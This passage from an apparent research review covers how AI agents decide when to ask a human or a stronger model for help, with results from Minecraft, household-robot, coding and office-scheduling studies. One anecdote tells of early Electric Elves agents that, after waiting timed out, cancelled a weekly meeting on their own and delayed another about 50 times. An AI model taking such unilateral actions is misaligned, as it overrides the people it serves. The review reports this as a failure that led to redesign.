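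### Asking a Minecraft expert

The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) knows what the user wants but not how to get it. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. When told to make a stone pickaxe, it may try to mine stone with its bare hands, which the game doesn't allow. Even with the right tool, it may wander over the surface looking for stone, while an experienced player would dig down. The agent needs answers about method, which any good player can give without knowing the user.

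The system, AHCE, has a fixed rule for when to ask. If the agent spends too many steps on part of a task, that attempt counts as a failure, and the agent tries to correct itself. After more than three failures in a row, it calls the expert.

A second language model then conducts the dialogue with the expert, who never controls the agent directly. The model reasons in text, writes a question, reads the expert's reply and either asks again or writes a corrected plan. The plan goes into the instructions of the model that directs the agent. It can also trigger a ready-made manoeuvre. For example, advice to leave the desert makes the agent walk forward for ten seconds.

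Wang and colleagues trained the dialogue model by reinforcement learning on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, rather than with people or on Minecraft. The model learned to query an outside source much as *Search-R1*'s model does. In use, the expert takes the place of the search engine. Using MuSiQue keeps knowledge of the game out of the training, but it also gives the model no practice with a source that rambles, hesitates or makes mistakes.

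In the tests, ten people with experience of Minecraft answered the agent's questions, each helping it through 15 tasks. For comparison, the researchers removed the dialogue model and showed these experts the agent's log of past actions instead. The times below are the average seconds an expert spent per task. All versions completed every easy task without help.

| Version | Medium tasks: success | Expert's time | Hard tasks: success | Expert's time |
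|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 64% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
| Dialogue, 7-billion-parameter model | 94% | 57 s | 78% | 122 s |
| Dialogue, 32-billion-parameter model | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

On hard tasks, access to an expert raises the success rate by 58 percentage points. The better dialogue model raises it by another 14 points and cuts the expert's time by three quarters. If the 15 tasks were divided equally among the three difficulty levels, each success rate comes from 50 trials, so the 14-point gain is seven more successful trials.

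The time saved is large, but its cause is uncertain. The dialogue model spares the expert from reading the log and also rewrites the advice as a plan, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Wang and colleagues also didn't test a dialogue model without the extra training, so an ordinary language model might have done as well.

AHCE's measure of the expert's time also leaves out waiting. A hard task lasted about 21 minutes with the larger model, and the agent could call at any point. An expert who had to stay available throughout would give up much more than 79 seconds. The measure also does not count the interruption itself, which Ask4Help's reward penalised.

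Wang and colleagues also varied how many failures the agent tolerates before it asks the expert. For a wooden sword, a medium task, success stayed at 100% with limits of up to five failures. For a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from almost 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply at higher limits. They attribute this to agents getting stuck in positions they couldn't recover from. Even with high limits, the expert still spent 50 to 60 seconds on the pickaxe, because the agent still needed knowledge it didn't have.

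A failure count is easy to apply to any agent because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But three failures may be too many to allow when a step is dangerous, and the agent may not need help that soon if trying again has no downside. Like KnowNo's rule, the count also doesn't account for the expert's skill.

### PACT: learning whether a question is needed

A household robot that helps the same person every day could learn to ask less as it gets to know them. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes with ten simulated people, each with a personality and a daily routine generated by a language model. Each day has 12 one-hour steps. At each step, the robot watches the person do the first part of an activity and has to help with the rest, using what it sees and its records of earlier days.

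The robot can ask questions at two points. It first guesses the person's intention and may ask about it. It then guesses what help that intention calls for and may ask about the task, such as which object the person needs. The task question is also a question of intent in the sense used above, because the person can answer it without knowing how the robot should do the work.

In the main version, the robot learns by reinforcement learning when to ask. Each decision earns one of four rewards, where *c* is the query cost:

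| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Robot acts alone | −1 | 1 |

Let *n* be the probability that the question is needed. The expected rewards are

- for asking, *n*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *n*)*c* = *n* − *c*;
- for acting alone, (1 − *n*) − *n* = 1 − 2*n*.

Asking is better when *n* − *c* > 1 − 2*n*, which gives

*n* > (1 + *c*)/3.

With *c* = 0.2, for example, the robot should ask when *n*, the probability of need, exceeds 0.4. At *n* = 0.5, asking earns 0.3 on average and acting alone earns 0. At *n* = 0.3, asking earns 0.1 on average and acting alone earns 0.4.

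Even if questions were free, the threshold would be one third, because a robot that asks needlessly loses the reward of 1 for correctly acting alone. The general inequality doesn't include this penalty, so under it a robot whose helper is always right should ask whenever *n* > *c*, where *c* is 0.2 in this example. The reward therefore makthe robot more reluctant to ask than the query cost alone would.

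The calculation covers one decision at a time. The robot also records each answer, which may make a later question unnecessary, so it has a reason to ask even below the threshold. But it also has a daily request budget, which is a reason to ask less.

He and colleagues compared this policy with two others that they trained and five that rely on prompts. One trained policy learns from labels for whether a question was needed. The other uses learning to defer, which assigns a penalty of *c*<sub>ask</sub> to every question and *c*<sub>err</sub> to every error that a question would have prevented. Its expected loss is lowest if it asks when *n* > *c*<sub>ask</sub>/*c*<sub>err</sub>. With penalties of 0.2 and 1, the threshold is 0.2, as in the general inequality.

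The policies trained by reinforcement learning and by learning to defer had the best overall balance between helping correctly and asking few questions. Both often asked many questions at first, then fewer or a steady number as their records grew. He and colleagues report that neither was clearly better, so the simpler deferral method may be enough. The policy trained on labels was more erratic and reacted strongly to changes in the person or home.

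Among the prompted policies, the one given two examples helped accurately but asked the most, while the one given no examples asked often and gained less. Two methods that reason through several sub-questions before each decision usually asked too little. A method that searches a tree of arguments makes 13 calls to the language model for each decision, but its rate of asking still fluctuated. Policies that could ask generally did better than those that couldn't, especially when the robot had only a video of the person's first action and no written description.

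To compare the policies, He and colleagues divide the number of correctly assisted steps by the number of steps plus the number of questions. Over 12 steps, six correct steps with no questions give 6/12, or 0.5, and nine correct steps with six questions give 9/18, also 0.5. An extra question raises the score only if it adds more correct steps, on average, than the current score, so each question has to help more as the robot improves. At a score of 0.7, a question has to raise the chance of correct help by over 70 percentage points. This favours policies that ask few questions. One of the cautious prompted methods scored well on several later days even though its average accuracy was lower.

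The simulation supplied all the answers. When the robot asks, the program replaces its guess with the person's true intention or need, so a policy that asks all the time can look accurate without understanding anyone. To support the realism of their simulated people, He and colleagues cite earlier validation studies, in which participants recognised the same simulated person from different behaviour 76% of the time. Those studies concern routines and personalities, and don't test whether real people would answer promptly, know what they wanted, or tolerate the robot's questions during the first few days.

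### From simulated users to people

One study of questions about intent did train on simulated users and then test on people, though it involved pictures instead of robots. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps a user describe an image for a program to generate. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The reward was the share of the removed details that the assistant's final description included.

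When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of missing details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guessing.

The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking. When it could ask up to two questions per missing detail and stop at any time, it asked fewer questions than in the first test and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details. This is probably because in training it always had to keep asking until the simulated user stopped answering or it used up its questions. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who lost patience at an unpredictable point, expecting it to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient simulated users, this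 version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

A preregistered study followed, with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants saw a photograph, described it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they liked. Compared with the untrained model, the assistant trained on patient simulated users produced images significantly closer to the photograph, with fewer questions and in less time. Skill in choosing questions about users' intent can therefore carry over from simulated users to real ones.

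The simulation had not predicted all of these results. In simulation, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer, because the reward limited the number of questions but not the effort of reading them. Every participant had the photograph to describe, so the assistant remains untested with people who have only a vague idea of the picture.

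## Agents that consult a language model instead of a person

The Minecraft experts spent a minute or two on each task, but nobody would do that thousands of times while an agent learns when to ask. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) gives cost and time as reasons for replacing human trainers with language models. A model answers at any hour for a few cents, without the loss of concentration seen in the paid advisors in the *Ask-AC* study. It can also read the agent's entire history before each reply.

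A language model can't settle questions of intent, so the agents in this section ask about method. For these questions *e*, the helper's chance of being right, depends on the model's ability. Unlike AFK's table of facts, a model can be wrong, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that repeated calls with the same prompt tend to repeat the same error, so asking again may not help.

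### Five calls to GPT-4

*BudgetMLAgent* (Gandhi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, limits how often an agent can request help. A free model, Gemini-Pro, works on machine-learning projects such as predicting house prices. It can take up to 30 actions and call GPT-4 at most five times. Gemini-Pro can request a call when it judges that it is stuck. A program also calls GPT-4 automatically if Gemini-Pro keeps failing to use the required format or picks an action it has already repeated three times in a row. These automatic calls count toward the five. After the fifth call, the program removes the request for help from Gemini-Pro's list of actions.

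Averaged over 11 tasks, the combined system succeeded in 33.0% of runs, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4 working alone. A run cost $0.054, or $0.120 if Gemini-Pro was not free, compared with an estimated $0.931 for GPT-4 alone. Results varied widely between tasks. The combined system did better than GPT-4 on three tasks and worse on five, and neither ever succeeded on the other three. Gandhi and colleagues did not compare the planner's requests with calls made at other moments, so their results don't show whether it asked at the right times.

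### Asking when the policy is uncertain

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested ASK, a system that uses the agent's own uncertainty to decide when to consult a language model. The agent has to cross a frozen lake, a grid of tiles with holes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 if it falls into a hole or runs out of time. Its policy is a small network trained by reinforcement learning. ASK leaves this network unchanged and consults a Qwen language model with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

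ASK estimates uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. ASK keeps it on and runs the network 100 times on the same position, with a dropout rate of 20%. Each run *i* gives slightly different action probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, and their average is *p̄*. ASK then adds two quantities:

- epistemic uncertainty, the average divergence of *p*<sub>i</sub> from *p̄*, which is high when the runs disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar positions;
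- aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of *p*<sub>i</sub>, which is high when each run is undecided.

Suppose half the runs put all their probability on going up and the other half put it all on going right. The epistemic part is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the aleatoric part is 0. If every run instead splits its probability evenly between up and right, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.69. The total is the same in both cases because it always equals the entropy of *p̄*. The gate therefore can't distinguish an agent that lacks experience from one that has two equally good routes and may need no help.

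If the total reaches a threshold, the agent consults the model. For each model and map size, an optimisation program tried ten thresholds between 0.10 and 1.20 on a separate set of validation maps. The best threshold depends on both the quality of the advice and the agent's need for it. It averaged 0.94 or more for the models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which limited the harm from their bad advice, and 0.48 for the largest model.

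The prompt gives the positions of the agent and the goal, the tiles up to two steps away in each direction, and the policy's choice, labelled as an autopilot suggestion. The model replies with one direction, which the agent follows if it is a valid action; otherwise, the agent follows the policy's choice. The prompt also includes instructions to avoid unsafe tiles and prefer moves toward the goal, so a short program could probably give similar advice.

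The table shows success rates over 100 episodes for an agent trained on 8×8 maps. The new 8×8 maps differ from the training maps only in where the holes are, while the smaller maps are outside the training distribution.

| Language model | New 8×8 maps: success | Steps with a consultation | 4×4 maps: success | 7×7 maps: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 79% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
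| 1.5 billion | 79% | 37% | 37% | 10% |
| 3 billion | 71% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 79% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 billion | 77% | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 79% | 43% | 95% | 58% |
| 72 billion | 79% | 29% | 95% | 68% |

On maps of the familiar size, no model helped. Most did no harm because they almost always repeated the policy's choice. The smallest model changed the action on only 0.1% of steps, although the agent consulted it on 59%. The 3-billion-parameter model changed it on 6.6% of steps, nearly half of those on which the agent consulted it, and success fell by 8 points. (The text of the paper describes these rates as shares of consultations, but the numbers only fit shares of all steps.)

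On smaller maps, the policy was useless by itself, but the agent did much better with either of the two largest models. The agent consulted the model at every step of these tests, so the gate wasn't choosing when to ask. The results therefore show how well each model steers when it makes every decision with a poor suggestion in its prompt. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining the policy with a language model, because language models acting alone scored close to zero. However, that comparison used maps of the familiar size, and even there the models reached 60% to 80% on the validation maps, a gap that the paper doesn't explain.

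The gate may also keep the agent from consulting a model at all. On the 7×7 validation maps, the agent never consulted five of the seven models, including the one with 32 billion parameters, and never reached the goal. On the test maps, it consulted the same models at every step. The paper doesn't explain this change either.

On the smaller test maps, the agent's uncertainty was a good indicator of when it needed help, but not of whether the model could help. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent wandered until time ran out.

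### Learning when a consultation pays

A controller can learn from results which consultations are worthwhile instead of relying on uncertainty. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small controller called ARIA. A cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, carries out the task as the executor, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acts as the advisor. ARIA can consult the advisor up to four times per task: before each new instruction to the executor, when progress stalls, and just before the executor delivers its result. The advisor reads the task and the full history and recommends next steps, which the executor may ignore.

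Training maximises the average of

*G* = *Y* − *κN*,

where *Y* is 1 if the executor solves the task and 0 otherwise, *N* is the number of consultations and *κ* is the query cost. Sowietzki and colleagues set *κ* = *λc̄*/Δ, where *c̄* is the average price of a consultation and Δ is the average amount spent per task by consulting at every opportunity. The dial *λ* is then roughly the price of consulting throughout, measured in solved tasks. For software repairs, a consultation cost 4.9 cents and consulting throughout cost 16.6 cents per task. With *λ* = 0.10, *κ* is 0.029, so a single consultation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

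ARIA doesn't read the history itself. A program summarises the situation by three facts:

- the stage, which is the first opportunity to consult, one of the next two, a later one, or delivery;
- the latest output, which is absent, free of recognised errors, or an error;
- whether the executor has already received advice.

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. The states don't include the executor's stated confidence, because language models are poor at locating their own mistakes.

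For each state, ARIA keeps one average for consulting and one for staying silent. It learns them by Monte Carlo updates, which use the final outcome instead of estimating the value of each step along the way. When a task ends, every decision receives the outcome minus the penalties for consultations from that decision on. Suppose the executor solves a repair task after consultations at the third opportunity and at delivery. The first consultation and the decisions to stay silent before it each receive 1 − 2 × 0.029 = 0.94, and the consultation at delivery receives 0.97. If the task had failed, these values would be −0.06 and −0.03. ARIA includes each value in the average for the matching state and action. To gather evidence about both actions, it makes 40% of its decisions at random at first and 10% later.

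After 150 to 162 training episodes, the researchers freeze the table. On new tasks, ARIA consults if the average for consulting is higher, and does not if the two averages are equal or the state is new. Neither language model receives any training.

### Results and the effect of timing

The researchers tested ARIA on repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and telecom customer service (τ²-bench). The table gives averages over three runs, and each cost covers an entire test set of 40 or 50 tasks.

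| Who decides when to consult | Software repair | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (executor alone) | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Chance | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| The system's own language model | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Every opportunity, up to four | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Fixed rule (start, stall, end) | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
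| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Nobody (advisor does the task) | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

ARIA closes between 44% and 81% of the gap between the two models for less than half the cost of using the advisor throughout. To measure how much of this comes from timing, the researchers compared ARIA with consulting the advisor at random, at a rate set to roughly match ARIA's total number of consultations. On software repair, ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than random timing did, using 2.78 consultations per task compared with 2.53. The extra 0.25 consultations per task are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

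The evidence from the other two benchmarks is weaker. On command-line tasks, ARIA beat random timing by 4 points, but both methods varied by about 5 points from run to run. On customer service, ARIA led by 7.5 points, but random timing used 12% fewer consultations. ARIA also tied with the fixed rule on command-line tasks, so learning when to consult did not improve success there, though it cost 9% less.

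Over half of ARIA's consultations on software repair came just before delivery. If the advisor objects at that stage, the executor gets one more round of revision, so some of the benefit may come from the extra attempt. The strategy of consulting at every opportunity probably did badly because it often used up its four calls before delivery. With ten calls, it solved 54.7% of the repair tasks, more than ARIA did, but cost about $27.80 compared with ARIA's $22.09. Timing therefore seems to matter most when consultations are limited.

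When the system's own language model decided when to consult the advisor, it did so only about once every two tasks, mostly late. ARIA's learned rules were not very consistent across controllers. Eight of the nine controllers (three per benchmark) chose to consult at delivery when the output looked clean and the executor had already received advice, but they agreed much less about most other states.

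### Measuring the advice as well as the need

For ASK, Monteiro and colleagues measure the agent's uncertainty, how often it consults the model and how often the model changes its action. They don't measure whether the advice was right, though a program could have checked each suggested move against the safe routes on the map. The only outcome they report is whether the agent reached the goal.

ARIA's training data come closer, because its random decisions let us compare consulting with not consulting in the same state. When a software repair was ready for delivery, showed no errors and had involved no earlier advice, consulting raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 15 to 85. This estimates *e* − *p*, the helper's advantage over the agent. Like Kiyani and colleagues' missed-support error, it reflects both the need for help and the quality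 of the help.

Whether consulting helps also depends on whether the executor follows the advice. An automatic judge attributed 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repair mainly to the executor ignoring its advisor. A human check of 40 failures from several of the methods matched the judge's verdict on 35. If a consultation fails this way, ARIA learns that consulting was not worthwhile, even if the advice was good.

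Shoaeinaeini and Harrison measure the adviser's uncertainty instead of the agent's. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 21,500 grid-world positions with the best action supplied by an oracle, until it was right 90% of the time. They then applied dropout to the adviser and used the entropy *H* of its averaged probabilities to weight its advice:

*P* = (1 − *H*) × *P*<sub>adviser</sub> + *H* × *P*<sub>agent</sub>.

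At *H* = 0.2, for instance, the adviser has 80% of the influence on the next action. *H* exceeded 0.5 for 80% of the advice that was wrong according to the oracle. For the other 20%, the adviser still outweighed the agent. The area under the reward curve was 4,319 with this method, 4,240 with the uncalibrated adviser and 938 with no adviser. Nearly all the benefit came from having a well-trained adviser, though every comparison used a single random seed.

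Shihab and colleagues separate the decision to ask from the decision to act on the reply. Before calling the language model, their controller predicts the possible replies and what the agent would do after each one. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the gain from asking exceeds the price of the call. The agent then follows the advice only if its lowest plausible estimate of the advised action's value is close to its highest plausible estimate for any action.

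Researchers tested a new controller, which decides when to ask for advice, on an agent learning to reach an object in a grid world. The adviser was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agents that never asked earned an average reward of 0.093. Those that always asked made about 3,400 calls over 60 episodes and earned only 0.056, because bad advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. Agents with a gate based on uncertainty alone made 557 calls and earned 0.087, slightly less than those that never asked. Agents with the new controller made 75 calls and earned 0.122. On a second task, the controller kept asking for advice but brought no improvement.

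The agent benefited mainly from asking rarely, and timing explains little of this gain. When both made the same number of calls, the controller clearly beat random timing in only one of four combinations of task and adviser. It never clearly beat a schedule that made the same number of calls early in training. Timing mattered more for ARIA, whose lead on software repair came largely from asking at the right moments.

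Shihab and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some replies. Their second test let through 47% of the corrupted replies and rejected about a third of the correct ones. When half the replies were corrupt, agents did slightly better without the test, because they kept more of the good advice. The test relies on the agent's own value estimates, which are likely to be least reliable in the states where the agent most needs help.

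## Helpers whose skill and availability are hidden

Unlike a language model, which replies within seconds at any hour, a person may be in a meeting, slow to answer or wrong. Many systems don't account for this. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) gave an image classifier an "ask for help" action that always earned a reward of 0.25, while naming the right digit earned 1. With such a helper, an agent only has to judge its own uncertainty. The same is true of KnowNo, whose guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the helper may not reply, the agent must also decide how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes.

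### Taking control back

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), using an office system called Electric Elves. Each member of a research group had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put its user forward to give talks. Its hardest decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but took an average of five minutes to answer a message at a workstation and an hour on a handheld computer.

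The first version of Friday learned from its user's choices when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly meeting when its time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced this with transfer-of-control strategies, sequences of steps that the agent plans in advance. An agent might try to decide by itself, delay the meeting if it can't decide in time, and then hand the decision to the user. Or it might ask the user first, wait five minutes, and take control back. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

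To compare strategies, let *P*(*t*) be the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *N*(*T*) the probability that no reply has come by time *T*. *Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, allowing for mistakes. *W*(*t*) is the total cost of leaving the decision open until time *t*. An agent that asks at time 0 and takes control back at time *T* can expect

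∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *P*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>H</sub>(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *N*(*T*) [*Q*<sub>A</sub>(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent deciding alone after waiting in vain.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 5. The user replies after five minutes with probability 0.6, after ten minutes with probability 0.2, and otherwise only after the deadline. Waiting costs 1 in total by five minutes, 4 by ten minutes and 20 by the deadline, when everyone's time has gone to waste. The strategies then have these values:

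- acting alone at once: 5;
- asking and waiting: 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × (−10) = 4.6;
- asking and taking control back after five minutes: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0;
- asking and taking control back after ten minutes: 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.8.

A rule that only chose between asking and acting would act alone and lose 2 points compared with the best strategy.

Friday could also postpone the meeting by five minutes if it gets no reply in the first five. The next five minutes of waiting would then reduce the payoff by 1, as the first five did, instead of by 3. If the delay itself reduces the payoff by 0.5, this strategy has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 7.4. It stops being worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 1.5.

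The agent benefits from taking back control here because each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the one before. If every minute did the same harm and the chance of a reply in the next minute never changed, an agent that was right to ask would be right to wait indefinitely, because its prospects after half an hour would be the same as at the start. Delays are most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, since a quick helper doesn't need the extra time and an absent one won't reply anyway.

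### Friday in daily use

Scerri and colleagues estimated the value of each strategy for Friday, assuming that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially. The user is an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask, then take control back | Ask, delay, then take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
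| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and waiting indefinitely does very badly in every case, with a best value of −277. When the user is away from the department and the meeting is large, asking first is no better than acting alone.

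The deployed Fridays chose their actions with a Markov decision process of 2,800 states per meeting, so they could change strategy as the user moved around. Their choices matched the best strategy in each row, except that they often added delays before asking. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the delays on its own. The earlier disasters did not recur, and the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too soon. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a controlled trial. People also adapted to the agents, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late.

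The agents turned out not to need the decision process for auctions that chose speakers for research talks, where the pattern of bids hardly changed from one auction to the next. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with three lines of code that left the choice to the team leader for a time and then took control back. On records of three auctions, the original process closed the auctions with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the short program closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining.

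### More requests at middling costs

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask the user. The number rose with the penalty, peaked at a middling value and then fell. When the penalty is small, mistakes do little harm and Friday can decide alone. When it is very large, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't reschedule. In between, Friday is least sure what to do, so the user's judgement is most useful.

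The count followed the same pattern when the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a different reason when the penalty was high. Friday's own decisions were poor in that case, but the penalty was too large for it to wait for a better one. These counts weight every state equally, however rarely Friday would enter it, so they don't show how often it would interrupt anyone.

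### An average reply time and an inference

Friday's designers gave it an average reply time for each kind of location, and it assumed that any reply was correct. It also assumed that the chance of a reply in the next minute was constant while the user stayed in one place, so it learned nothing about the user from silence.

An agent could instead treat the user's availability as a hidden state and infer it. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at a desk, where replies take five minutes on average, or away from it, where they take an hour. At first, the chance of a reply within five minutes is 36%. If none comes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the user is at the desk from 50% to 29%, and the chance of a reply in the next five minutes falls to 24%. An agent that kept using the overall average would still expect 36% and wait too long.

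Electric Elves partly made up for this by letting users tell the agents about themselves. For example, a user who always answered when in the office at meeting time could forbid their agent, Friday, from acting alone in that situation, and Friday then planned within that constraint.

### People who can say where the robot is

Friday served one user, but a robot in a building can choose whom to ask. *Modeling humans as observation providers using POMDPs* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2011) treats people as a source of evidence for a robot that is unsure of its state. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) sets out the model and adds a way to learn its parameters. A robot that has lost track of its position asks the occupant of a nearby office, who can tell the robot where it is but doesn't direct it.

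Each occupant has an availability *α*, the probability that they answer, and an accuracy *η*, the probability that an answer is right. With *α* = 0.7 and *η* = 0.9, the robot gets the right answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% and none 30%. Asking the same person again doesn't help, because they would give the same answer, whereas a second reading from a noisy sensor might be better. The robot also incurs a known penalty for asking each occupant, but only if that person replies. Rosenthal and colleagues reason that an ignored request bothers nobody, so the robot can try people who seldom answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by contrast, counts even a withdrawn question as an interruption.

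Because helpers stay in their offices, the robot has to account for where it can get help when it plans its route. The researchers surveyed availability in 78 offices and modelled a part of the building containing 37 of them. The robot's planned route to a laboratory was longer than the shortest path but passed more people who were likely to be available. The researchers expected such routes to increase the number of successful trips, but they didn't measure this with a robot.

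The robot usually has to learn how available and accurate its helpers are while it works. This is hard because a robot that needs to ask where it is can't be certain whom it has asked. If nobody replies, the program lowers its availability estimate for every office the robot might be outside, in proportion to the probability that the robot is there. If that probability is 0.75 for one office and 0.25 for another, the first office receives three quarters of the total reduction. An occupant who never answers will therefore also lower the estimate for a neighbour who always does.

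In a small simulation with two helpers, one was available 70% of the time and the other 40%. When both were always accurate, the program estimated these rates at 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. It could also learn availability and accuracy at the same time. When each helper was wrong half the time, the program learned accuracy sooner for the helper it visited more often. The estimates generally took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. At ten trips a day, a robot would need over three months to learn about just two people.

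Learning also reduced the robot's reward. The robot received 10 for a correct final move, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for each answered question. Over 10,000 runs, the learning robot averaged 3.0, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values from the start. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a robot that never asked could average 5 by choosing the more likely position, which would be right 75% of the time. Rosenthal and colleagues' own comparison, a robot that always followed its current best policy without exploring, averaged 4.7. They still prefer their method because the non-exploring robot earned very little when it first chose the path with the less available helper.

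Unlike Friday, the program uses each person's record to make an estimate about that person. But the estimate is a long-run average, so an estimate of 70% at ten in the morning is still 70% at lunchtime, and the robot can't tell an unwilling occupant from a willing one who is busy.

### Separating the person from the moment

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues tried to make that distinction in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021). In an online game, people played an office computer technician with jobs to finish in various rooms, often under time pressure. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The 140 players received 1,260 requests and led the robot to the right room in 29.3% of them.

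The fitted model gives the probability of help as

1 / (1 + exp(−*f*)), where *f* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*bρ*.

Here *b* is how busy the person is, from 0 (free time) to 1 (no time to spare), *ρ* is how often the robot has asked in their last five meetings, and *h* is the person's helpfulness. The robot can't observe *h*, which varies between people with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5.89.

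If the robot has asked for help in two of the last five meetings, a moderately busy person (*b* = 1/7) of average helpfulness will help with probability 0.20. The probability is 0.74 for someone one standard deviation more helpful than average and 0.02 for someone one standard deviation less helpful. A robot that used only the average would treat all three alike.

The robot starts with the population's distribution of *h* and updates it after each request. If the helpful and unhelpful kinds of person just described are equally likely at first, a refusal lowers the probability of the helpful kind from 50% to 21%. But if the person was very busy (*b* = 1/3), a refusal lowers it only to 40%, because even helpful people often refuse when they are that busy. Nanavati and colleagues also add a correction that slows this learning, since their model doesn't explain everything people do. The robot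 can ask someone partly to find out how helpful they are, because its planning accounts for its uncertainty about *h*.

In a second study, 100 people each met two robots. One robot used the full model, and the other ignored either the person's helpfulness or the circumstances. Each robot met the person 20 times. It scored 1 point for each correct room and lost 0.2 for each request.

| The robot considers | Requests | Help received | Requests refused or ignored | Reward |
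|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and circumstances | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.74 |
| Circumstances only | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.87 |
| Person only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.80 |

The full model earned about 1.5 times as much as either alternative, mainly by avoiding requests that people would have refused. It beat the robot that ignored personality by a statistically significant margin on every measure in the table except the amount of help received.

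This is the clearest inference of a hidden helper state in these studies, but the state is simple. In the model, a person's helpfulness never changes, and the robot knows exactly how busy they are, which a physical robot would have to estimate. The model also counts wrong directions as no help, so it covers willingness but not skill. A robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women more than men, because people expect women to be more helpful, and they suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly.

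### Robots that explore under supervision

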